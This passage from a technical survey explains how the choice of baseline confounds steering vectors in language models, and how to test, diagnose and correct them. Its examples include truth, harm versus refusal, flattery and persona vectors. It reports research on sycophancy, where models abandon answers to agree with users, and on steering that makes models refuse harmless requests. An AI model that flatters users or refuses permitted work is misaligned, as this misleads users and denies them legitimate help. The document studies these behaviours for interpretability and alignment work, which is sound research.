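How much of $\mathbf{t}_P$ a vector contains also depends on the layer. In Llama 2 13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones, and similar in still later ones. The formula accounts for all three stages, because $\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P$ and $\mathbf{t}_G-\mathbf{t}_P$ are nearly opposite when $\mathbf{t}_P$ is much longer than $\mathbf{t}_G$, perpendicular when the two are equally long, and nearly parallel when $\mathbf{t}_G$ is much longer.

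Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had worked at layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, but truth was less mixed with polarity in the middle layers.

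Between layers 4 and 10, classifiers trained on affirmative statements classified almost all new affirmative statements correctly but almost all negated ones incorrectly, so testing only on affirmative statements would have missed the problem. At later layers, the same training data gave a direction that worked on both. With this confound, choosing a later layer can partly make up for leaving negated statements out of the training data.

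More capable models also seem to mix the two less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained classifiers on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a weak test, though, and the layer used in each model may have been at a different stage of the change just described.

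A truth direction that works on negated statements may still not work with a different prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one from the statements alone. These directions came from classifiers and can differ from a difference in means, but the result suggests building a truth vector from prompts similar to those it will be used on.

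### Harm and refusal

Subtracting activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones also gives a vector that could represent harm, refusal or both. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the two sets differ both in how harmful the requests are and in whether the model is about to refuse.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also collected less common cases in which a model refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one. They then checked whether the activations on these requests more closely resembled those on refused harmful requests or those on accepted harmless ones.

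Subtracting the same two sets of requests can give mainly a harm direction or mainly a refusal direction, depending on which token the activations come from. At the last token of the request itself, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmless request that the model went on to refuse resembled other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request resembled other refused ones.

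Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between the harm and refusal directions by adding each to the activations on harmless requests. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The wording helps separate the two concepts because the model has to answer "Certainly" to report harm, whereas a vector that only made it sound unwilling would push it towards "No".

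*HARC* (2026) later supported the separation, finding that the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at the layer where they differed most. But a harm direction that is separate from refusal can still capture something other than harm. In 71 of 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a harm direction read at the last token of the request mostly reflected the identity of that token. The harmful and harmless requests in that study tended to end differently, so moving to an earlier token replaced one confound with another.

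### When a mixed vector still works

In all three cases, the original two sets lack a comparison that would separate the ideas. For truth, negated statements can supply it, and for harm, requests where harm and refusal don't coincide can. Adding these texts makes all four combinations available, so either idea can vary while the other stays fixed. For a category and one of its members, one of the four combinations is impossible, because nobody can reason as a Kantian without applying some ethical theory. Cancelling the category therefore requires subtracting another member of it.

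Whether the mixture matters depends on what the vector is for. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a mixture of the two could be used to increase refusals. The mixture would be unsuitable for detecting harmful requests, because a refusal direction would miss those that the model accepts.

A vector for a neighbouring concept can also work in place of the target's vector where the two concepts are correlated. Marks and Tegmark built a likelihood vector from text that had nothing to do with facts, by subtracting activations on passages with an unlikely last word from those on passages with a likely one. They used it to make Llama 2 13B treat false Spanish–English translations as true. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 means complete success, close to the 0.77 scored by a vector built from true and false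 statements about cities. The probability of these translation statements correlates with their truth at 0.95. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so the likelihood vector would probably push the model the wrong way. It was also much worse than the city vector at making the model treat true translations as false, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.90.

The direction that best detects a concept across situations isn't always the best one for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on several kinds of truth and dishonesty together, including cases where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. This gave a general direction that detected falsehood across all of them. After removing the general directions, they also found narrow ones that each worked for only one kind. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B on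 factual questions, most of the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, about 5–7% in the relative probability of the right answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with agreement with the user, which is irrelevant to a plain factual question.

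## How can one tell what a vector has captured?

People make three claims about steering vectors. The first is that adding the vector changes how much of the named property appears in the output. The second is that this effect comes from that property and not from a confound or a neighbouring concept. The third is that the effect holds on new kinds of text. Each claim needs its own test, and most published checks cover only the first.

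### Why beating a random vector is not enough

A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to every feature, so it contains hardly any of the target, topic, style or answer format. A vector made entirely of topic could therefore outperform it. Xu and Sun point out that this comparison also fails to separate the effect of what an instruction names from the general effect of receiving an instruction.

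Random vectors are also easy to outperform. In a small control experiment in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a random direction moved behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The typical side effect of a real vector was about thirty times larger.

Tuning can narrow the gap between language vectors and random ones. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the two. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, vectors for particular languages scored only 0.19 to 1.29 points higher than random vectors, partly because searching for the best layer, strength and position helps random vectors too. On mathematics problems, the language vectors scored 65.87, compared with 62.43 for random vectors of the same length. The direction evidently matters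 on the mathematics problems, but a vector for "not English" might beat random vectors by the same margin.

Testing specificity requires a rival explanation to compare against. The competing-target test uses the vector for a competing concept, and the cross-rule transfer test uses problems where the favoured label is wrong. Testing the third claim requires text that differs from the original in format, subject or wording. Gangloff, for example, found that the mathematical concept vectors affected a text's content only where the concept was already relevant, and so considers steering at best a weak validation of them.

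Even thorough behavioural tests may not identify a unique direction. For small changes, adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to an activation changes the model's output scores by roughly $\alpha\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ contains the rate at which each score changes with each activation coordinate. If $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{v}_0=\mathbf{0}$, then $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0$ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on five traits, including politeness and sentiment, in two small models. They built two versions of each vector, one as a difference in means and the other by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is convincing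 only for traits where both versions clearly worked, because two vectors that barely steer would also have matching effects.

### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

One can also inspect the vector itself. The quickest method is the logit lens, the vocabulary reading that revealed "Pakistan" in the vector for answering in Urdu. It takes seconds and exposes unwanted topics well, because topics have characteristic words.

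There is some evidence that these readings relate to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used a logit-lens measure to predict which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between predictions and results across five models. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors that make a model perform a task even though their top tokens don't reveal the task. The two results are probably compatible. A vector for a concept with a characteristic word can steer by making that word likely, whereas a vector for naming capitals must produce a different word for each country, so it need not point toward any one of them.

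An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence that a vector has captured nothing. Attributes such as length or the position of an answer may have no characteristic words. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found many words related to caution in a vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely, but nothing interpretable in the vectors for its other tasks. A readable list can also mislead. *SV-Detect* (2026), which builds vectors to tell AI-written text from human writing, warns that tokens appearing at only one layer are likely to be artefacts. Xenos and colleagues add that this method doesn't measure how token probabilities change during generation, because it skips the layers between the vector and the output.

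### Reading the texts that activate it most

The other common method, which Anthropic used on Claude's emotion vectors, is to run the model over many documents, take the dot product of the vector with the activation at every token, and read the passages with the highest values. This can reveal attributes that no single word expresses, such as a sarcastic tone.

The top-scoring passages can look right even when the vector is mostly confound. In the earlier worked example, the target has length 1, the topic has length 2 and the contaminated vector is (1, 1.6). Relative to a text with neither attribute, a text with only the target scores 1, one with only the topic scores 3.2, and one with both scores 4.2. The highest-scoring passages will have both, so a reader looking for the target will find it in every one. The confound becomes visible only further down the ranking, where passages with the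 topic alone outrank those with the target alone. Reading passages from the middle of the range as well, and scoring some texts chosen to have one attribute without the other, therefore helps to reveal it.

The method also can't show whether a sarcasm vector responds to sarcastic recipes if the collection contains none. And it tests what a vector detects, which may differ from what the vector does when added to the model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the emotion vectors that detected emotions well mostly moved the model's ratings of activities in the wrong direction.

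A newer option is to ask another model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations inserted into their own processing, including differences between activations. One could ask such an oracle whether a "politeness" vector is related to emails. A "no" would not rule this out, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuned oracles can miss particular concepts.

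### Agreement between the individual differences

With matched pairs, one can check how closely each pair's difference aligns with the average difference, which is the steering vector. Braun measured this alignment as a mean cosine for each of the 36 multiple-choice datasets mentioned earlier. Datasets with higher alignment tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, those ratios correspond to mean cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

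Vectors for the more steerable datasets also stabilized faster as Braun added pairs. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Agreement and speed of stabilization are both useful diagnostics because they can be measured without steering the model.

Agreement doesn't show that the vector represents the target, because a confound present in every pair also raises agreement. Suppose the target has length 1 and each pair's difference also contains noise of length 3, at right angles to everything else. The mean cosine is then $1/\sqrt{1+9}\approx 0.32$. If the answer letter adds the same component of length 2 to every difference, also at right angles to the target, the mean cosine rises to $\sqrt{5/14}\approx 0.60$.

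| Answer letters | Agreement between pairs | Cosine of the vector with the target |
|---|---|---|
| No letter effect | 0.32 | 1 |
| Target answer always "A" | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Target answer "A" in half the pairs | 0.27 | 1 |

If the target answer is always "A", agreement between the pairs nearly doubles while the vector becomes much worse. Balancing the letters corrects the vector but lowers agreement, because half the pairs now differ by "A minus B" and half by "B minus A". Someone who chose between these datasets by agreement alone would pick the one that gives the worse vector.

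Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats shows something similar in real data. For the formats that use contrasting instructions instead of an answer letter, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets, probably because every pair contains the same contrast between instructions. Vectors from these formats steered no more reliably than the others, but all the tests used the plain lettered format, which may have favoured vectors built from it.

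The same comparison shows why average effects are a poor guide to whether two vectors are the same. For many pairs of formats, the datasets that were easy to steer with one format were also easy to steer with the other (correlations above 0.8). The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed and sometimes negative. So two vectors for one behaviour can have the same average effect but help on different questions.

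Braun concludes that better prompts are unlikely to make steering reliable, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't rule out that some datasets were poor examples of their behaviours.

### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that people can often interpret. But Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that applying one directly to a steering vector gives misleading results. They built a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B and used an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features.

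As a control, the researchers also fed the autoencoder a vector of zeros, which should contain no features. The output was almost the same as for the corrigibility vector. Feature 4888 was the strongest in both, with a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros, and four of the top five features were the same. Vectors for six other behaviours gave similar lists of features.

The subtraction causes this. Ordinary activations contain the shared offset, which is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the autoencoder has learned to add a constant of about 86 to compensate. Subtraction removes the offset from the steering vector, so the constant shows up as if it were a feature of the vector. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because that doesn't restore the offset.

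A second problem is that the autoencoder allows only positive amounts of each feature. That works for an activation, but a difference between two activations should contain negative amounts of whatever is more common in the baseline. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51% were more active on the baseline side, and the autoencoder can't give any of them a negative amount. It can also give a positive amount to the wrong feature. For example, feature 14004 was active mainly on the baseline, so its true amount in the vector is negative. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction, so the autoencoder gave it a positive amount, even though it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

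Mayne and colleagues hoped that a better decomposition could expose confounds. All their corrigibility questions concern changes to a language model's behaviour, so they suspected that the vector might include features related to computer science and language modelling. They didn't test this. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its subject should mostly cancel. But the vector could still include features specific to accepting changes to software, as opposed to accepting correction in general, because no pair in the dataset separates the two.

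One proposal is to run the sparse autoencoder on the target and baseline activations separately, then subtract the resulting feature values. Each input is then an ordinary activation, and the difference in feature values can be negative. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses this approach for languages, subtracting the average features of all other languages from those of the target language. But the subtraction doesn't automatically find the features that matter. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) notes that selecting features by their difference between the two sets often picks up punctuation and common function words.

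Another solution is to keep the autoencoder's features but find their amounts with a separate search that allows negative values. *Line of Sight* (2025) did this for image categories in a vision-language model. About 20 features were enough to steer comparably to the original vector, and the positive and negative ones matched the two categories in the contrast. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing offset by training their autoencoder on differences.

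### Measuring side effects

One can also test a vector's specificity by measuring how steering with it changes other behaviours. Ong and colleagues did this for 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking clarifying questions and detecting harmful intent. They built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then steered at five strengths on 96 test prompts, and a separate language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours.

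They first screened the test prompts in a trial run. The construct check tested whether steering a behaviour moved that behaviour's own score. The discriminant check tested whether this effect was at least 1.5 times as large as the largest effect on any other behaviour. These checks applied to sets of prompts, and the criterion for vectors was easier to meet. A vector counted as valid if it significantly moved its own score in the right direction on at least one kind of prompt, and never significantly in the wrong direction. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors passed in each model. Passing shows that a vector affects its own behaviour but not that it affects only that behaviour, and the side effects show how unspecific a valid vector can be.

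Each valid vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. These effects appeared in 33% to 50% of all combinations tested, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points.

A single axis, from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in these changes. In unsteered answers, the main axis of the scores accounted for only 9–10% of the variance, so the pattern isn't just an artifact of the scoring model. The baseline may be one source. If prompts that express a behaviour also tend to invite fuller answers than prompts that suppress it, elaboration will enter many of the vectors as a confound. But a side effect alone doesn't show that a vector is contaminated, because some behaviours, such as giving examples, take more words,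 and later layers may respond to different vectors in similar ways.

Comparing the vectors' directions would not have predicted these effects. The cosine between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one affected the other, and the best refinement of it explained 23%. Cosine is symmetric, but the effect often depended on which of the two behaviours was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. A low cosine with a model's refusal vector was also no evidence that steering with a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

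Ong and colleagues also used unsteered text to train a predictor of how a vector will change as it passes through later layers. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The predictor is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't replace testing. The scores also warrant some caution because a human rater agreed well with them on only 4 of 15 behaviours, although a second language model ranked the answers almost identically.

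### A cheap check with a second baseline

Scoring 67 behaviours is impractical for most people. An easier check is to keep the target set, rebuild the vector with a baseline that has different flaws, and compare the two vectors. Any difference between them comes from the baselines, as with the three vectors for love.

Suppose the target set is polite emails. Subtracting a baseline of angry emails cancels the email format but makes the vector push away from anger. Encyclopaedia articles contain no anger, so subtracting them instead avoids that push, but it leaves the email format in the vector. Let the directions for politeness, anger and email format be at right angles, with lengths 1, 1 and 2.

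| Baseline | Politeness | Away from anger | Email format | Cosine with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry emails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |

The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.32. One can rule out noise by splitting the texts into random halves and building each vector once from each half. If the two versions of each vector have a cosine of 0.95, the low cosine between the original vectors must come from the baselines, and at least one vector contains a lot besides politeness.

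The next step is to scale both vectors to the same length, steer with each on new prompts, such as requests for a recipe, and score the answers for politeness and the suspected extras. If both vectors make the recipes more courteous but only the second adds "Dear customer" and a signature, the courtesy is more likely to be the shared part, and the letter-writing comes from the encyclopaedia baseline. Comparing effects is necessary because vectors with low cosine similarity can produce similar behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath found, and because a small difference in direction may still matter at high strength. Comparing prompt by prompt is best because two vectors can have the same average score but affect individual prompts differently.

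Comparing vectors from two baselines can't reveal a confound that both baselines leave in. If a chatbot wrote all the polite emails and people wrote both baselines, each vector also contains the chatbot's style. If that style component had a length of 2, it would raise the cosine between the vectors from 0.32 to 0.68 only because they share the confound. Exposing the confound requires a baseline written by the same chatbot.

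## How should a baseline be chosen for a given purpose?

A good baseline resembles the target set in everything except the property the vector is meant to capture. No real baseline matches that closely, so the choice depends on which unwanted differences are acceptable for the purpose. Someone who wants a chatbot to write like Shakespeare can accept a vector that also contains rhyme, but a vector that responds to every long reply is unacceptable for detecting flattery.

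### A procedure

1. Write the comparison as a sentence that names both sides, such as "replies that compliment the user, compared with equally friendly replies that don't". The phrase "a flattery vector" names only one side.
2. List what else could differ between the two sets, such as topic, length, format, author and instructions.
3. Hold each item on the list fixed within pairs, or make it equally common on both sides. Label whatever you can't balance, so that you can correct for it later.
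4. Choose the token position, and check that the tokens there don't differ systematically between the sides.
5. Build the vector from some topics and keep other topics for testing.
6. Steer on new prompts, and score the outputs for the listed attributes as well as the target. Repeat with a second baseline that has different flaws.
7. Publish the baseline with the vector, including who wrote the texts, how you filtered them, and the layer and token position.

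A simple classifier can help with step 2 before anyone runs the model. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm. Each set was supposed to keep the facts, the recommendation and the degree of agreement fixed. They tried to control length too, but the very warm reply was still longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of the sets. A classifier given only seven surface features, such as word count, punctuation and pronouns, sorted replies into cold, neutral and warm with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common class. However, some surface cues are part of the trait, as with flattery, which is hard to write without the word "you".

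Step 5 matters because a vector that contains topic information will do well on new texts about the same topics. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions to a hospital system, puts each cluster of topics in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

Step 7 matters because readers can learn little from the method's name. Ong and colleagues point out that researchers use "difference of means" loosely, even for methods that subtract a single pair of prompts without averaging.

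The table lists common purposes and a reasonable baseline for each.

| Purpose | Baseline | What it cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards a genre or style with no opposite | Average of ordinary text | Shared offset | Length, author and format of the target texts; a push away from whatever the ordinary text contains |
| Steer towards a trait that one can describe | Same questions under the contrary instruction | Questions; the effect of being instructed | Everything else the two instructions change |
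| Steer towards one member of a category | Average of the other members, equally weighted | The category; shared style | Stock details of that member; any skew in the list |
| Change a behaviour that has no ready counterexamples | The whole dataset | General features of the data | Position in the text; a push away from the model's usual behaviour |
| Detect a property | Texts without it, in every topic and format where the detector will run | Every attribute balanced | Attributes nobody listed |
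| Support a claim about what a model represents | Matched pairs, plus a vector for a rival concept | Everything fixed within the pairs | Effects that occur only in that kind of text |

### A vector for flattery

"Flattery" can mean at least two things. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (whether a model adopts the user's position) from praise (how positively it evaluates the user or their work). Suppose we want a vector for praise.

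In the data, a user states a belief, and the reply is a short remark followed by the right answer. The remark is a compliment in the target version, such as "What a brilliant observation", and neutral but about the same length in the baseline version, such as "That is a question about rivers". The rest of the reply is identical.

Four other attributes vary, with two values each: the topic (rivers or arithmetic), the length of the answer (a sentence or a paragraph), the format (prose or a list) and whether the user is right. Each of the 16 combinations occurs with and without the compliment, which makes 32 kinds of reply, and ten examples of each give 320 replies. Each value is equally common in replies with and without the compliment, so the four attributes cancel in the subtraction.

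If one of these crossings is missing, the vector includes the corresponding attribute in proportion to how much the two sets differ on it. The last column of this table lists the likely side effect of subtracting the vector to make a model flatter less.

| Missing crossing | How it could happen | What enters | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Compliments come from chats about poems, neutral replies from chats about tax | Poetry | The model drifts away from poetry |
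| Length | The compliment is an extra sentence, with nothing in its place in the baseline | Longer replies | Shorter replies |
| Answer format | Compliments appear in prose, neutral replies in lists | Prose | More lists |
| Whether the user is right | Only users who are right get compliments | Agreement | The model is less willing to confirm true statements |

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found the side effect listed in the bottom row. The steering vector was the average activation before Llama 3 8B disagreed with a user minus the average before it agreed, whether or not the user was right. On topics where the model tended to agree with both of two opposite opinions, such as whether cats or dogs are better, adding the vector cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%. Before steering, the model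 agreed more than 93% of the time in both cases. A test with only false statements would not have shown this side effect because the model already rejected them.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) varied praise independently of whether the user was right, using arithmetic and simple facts that the models reliably knew. They also included neutral remarks such as "That's a passable question", so that the praise vector wouldn't just represent the presence of an opening remark. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to the vectors for agreeing with true and with false claims. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3 30B with the praise vector changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points and the rate of either kind of agreement by at most 0.4. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 38.8 and 7.9, so steering separated praise from agreement less cleanly.

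The test for praise was narrow, however. The steered model had to complete the words "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the adjective was positive, so a vector for general positivity might pass too.

The data also lack examples of deserved praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced the users as professors, so calling them brilliant for solving a simple subtraction problem was plainly excessive. This makes the labels unambiguous, but a vector built from such data can't separate excessive praise from praise in general, and subtracting that vector might also remove earned compliments. To isolate the excess, researchers need the four-average design described earlier, here with replies to poor work and to good work, each with and without a compliment.

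Warmth also belongs on the list. When Ogasawara and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector from the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, the model chose the sycophantic answer 46% of the time instead of 85%, but it also chose the warm answer only 26.5% of the time instead of 61.5%. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised warmth only to 30%, or to about 43% after they mathematically separated the two directions. They attribute the remaining loss to an overlap in how the model represents the two traits, which a better baseline might not remove. But friendly baseline replies at least keep the data from adding to the loss of warmth.

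The scoring method should be chosen as carefully as the vector. *FIGS* (2026) has 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening, but one reaches the conclusion the evidence supports and the other endorses the user's view regardless. An existing measure of excessive validation flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the others. Someone testing a flattery vector with that measure would mostly be measuring warmth.

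The end of the reply is a sensible token position in this design. Both versions end in the same words, so subtraction cancels the identity of the last token, and the activations there can differ only because of the earlier remark. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared token positions in Llama 3.3 70B. Directions from the final token separated the behaviours almost perfectly on new data, and the directions from arithmetic and from factual claims had a cosine similarity of 0.68. Two tokens earlier, separation was not far above chance and the cosine similarity was −0.12.

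The 16 combinations also provide a check on the result, because each gives its own difference between complimentary and neutral replies. If these differences vary by more than noise would explain, a single vector may not suit every context.

### Repairing unbalanced data

Often the data already exist and are skewed by a confound such as topic. If the topics are labelled, taking the difference within each topic and then averaging these differences removes the confound.

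Take the earlier example, in which 90% of the target texts and 10% of the baseline texts are on a topic. The target feature has length 1 and the topic shifts activations by 2. Ignoring noise and the shared offset, the four kinds of text have these activations, with the target coordinate first:

| | On the topic | Off the topic |
|---|---|---|
| With flattery | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Without flattery | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

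As before, the raw vector is (1, 1.6). Within the topic, the difference is (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0). Off the topic, it is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). The average of the two is (1, 0), the target alone. In general, with $K$ topics,

$$\mathbf{v} \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{T,k} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{B,k}\right)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{T,k}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{B,k}$ are the average activations on the target and baseline texts about topic $k$. Duplicating texts until both sides have the same mix of topics, as White did with photographs, gives the same vector when every topic has equal weight.

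The repair requires topic labels, and every topic has to occur on both sides of the subtraction. The labels also have to be specific, because a label as broad as "medicine" would not remove a difference between research papers and bedside conversations.

Giving the rare combinations as much weight as the common ones makes the vector noisier. With 100 texts on each side, ten texts in each rare combination, and a noise level of 1, the random error in each coordinate is about 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the raw difference. A balanced dataset of 36 texts per side would be just as noisy, but this random error is still much smaller than a systematic error of 1.6.

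The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of confounds, and many combinations will have no texts. A linear regression of the activations on flattery and all the labelled confounds needs fewer texts, but it assumes that the attributes' effects on the activations are additive.

If flattery has a different effect in each topic, how the topics are weighted matters too. Equal weights give the average effect over topics, so someone who will use the vector mainly on poems should give poems more weight.

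### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as an automatic way to get a vector for a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, and the resulting vector can monitor a trait as well as steer it. Later studies have reused the recipe with small changes:

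1. A language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and a set of questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and answers on the wrong side of 50 are dropped.
4. The average activation on the remaining discouraged answers is subtracted from the average on the encouraged ones.

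*Neural Transparency* (2025) applies this to sycophancy and other traits in a small Llama model. *Persona Matters* (2026) also drops incoherent answers. It computes each vector three ways: from the average over the prompt, the average over the answer, and the last token of the prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions to build each vector and a separate 20 to test it.

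As with other contrary instructions, the subtraction cancels the questions and the effect of being instructed. The filter removes answers in which the model ignored its instructions. The recipe doesn't control for length or warmth, and a prompt that asks for sycophancy may produce agreement and praise together. Whoever writes the prompts decides what the trait means, so the prompts should be published with the vector. According to *PERSONA* (2026), larger models write prompts that give vectors that steer slightly better, but a vector can steer better without isolating the trait.

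The filter can also undo part of the balance. Suppose half of the questions show the user's own writing and half are factual. Under the flattering prompt, 90% of the answers about writing pass the filter but only 30% of the factual ones do, while every answer under the discouraging prompt passes. Writing then makes up 75% of the target set and 50% of the baseline. If that topic shifts activations by 2 units, it adds 0.5 units to the vector. Taking the difference within each question and then averaging over questions prevents this. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) filters on the gap between the scores under opposed prompts, which is closer to keeping or dropping whole pairs.

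### Painless Activation Steering

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, build vectors from any labelled multiple-choice dataset, with nobody writing prompts. The model answers the training questions, and a program sorts them into right and wrong. There are three ways to form the two sets:

| Version | Target set | Baseline | Same questions on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full questions | Questions the model got right, with all the options | Questions it got wrong, with all the options | No |
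| All answers | Questions it got right, with its answer | Questions it got wrong, with its answer | No |
| Wrong only | Questions it got wrong, with the right answer | The same questions, with the model's answer | Yes |

In the paper's illustration, the model correctly answers a question about the colour of a tiger but gives London as the capital of France. The first two versions subtract a text about France from one about tigers. With many questions, such chance differences in subject average out, but any subject on which the model does consistently better stays in the vector. The wrong-only version subtracts "London" from "Paris" after the same question, so the subject cancels.

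Even the wrong-only version has a confound. The baseline answer is always the one the model chose, so the vector combines "right" with "not what the model would say". If the mistakes also fall mostly in one class, the vector includes the answer label, as in the logic problems of Yuan and Vlachos. For example, if a model wrongly calls many actions acceptable, the vector would favour the answer "unacceptable". Yuan and Vlachos recommend plotting how often the model gives each answer before and after steering, which would show this bias.

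Cui and Chen tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering improved scores on social bias, moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy, but didn't consistently help with knowledge and reasoning. The wrong-only version, which is the cleanest comparison, didn't always score highest. It did best on bias, but on sycophancy it did no better than the other two versions in one model and worse in the others.

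The sycophancy result is less impressive than it looks. With the other two versions, the steered models gave the "correct" answer almost every time. (The reported gains and starting accuracies add up to slightly more than 100%, so they presumably come from different runs.) But in the printed example, a liberal politician asks how much more the country should do for equal rights, and the correct answer is "Nothing at all". If the other questions work the same way, a model gets a perfect score by always contradicting the user. A model that ignored the user's politics would agree with a balanced group of users about half the time. Asking each question on behalf of users from both sides, as Buchan did, would show whether a model ignores the user's politics or just contradicts the user.

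The sycophancy vectors also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 21 percentage points across models and versions. Cui and Chen attribute this to very high steering strengths, and the loss was smaller when they capped the strength. The pipeline takes under two minutes, so its output is a quick starting point, but it is still necessary to check what right and wrong answers have in common in each dataset.

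### Matched pairs or natural text

Tightly matched pairs make it clear what the vector contains, but people seldom write like the examples in them. A vector built from compliments about subtraction may not work when someone shares a manuscript they have spent years on. Vennemeyer and colleagues checked their agreement vectors on more natural conversations, but found no natural benchmark for praise.

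Matching can also introduce a new difference between the texts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) generates both texts of each pair from the same instruction, so their shared subject cancels in the subtraction. But the template for the target text calls for the concept even if the result is "not fully coherent". Unless the baseline texts are also allowed to be less coherent, the vector may include incoherence.

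Broad text covers how people really write but leaves the confounds uncontrolled. A compromise is to collect natural text from several sources, label the main confounds, and take the difference within each source. The variety of examples seems to matter more than their number. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which detectors stopped improving with more examples of the same kind but kept improving with new kinds.

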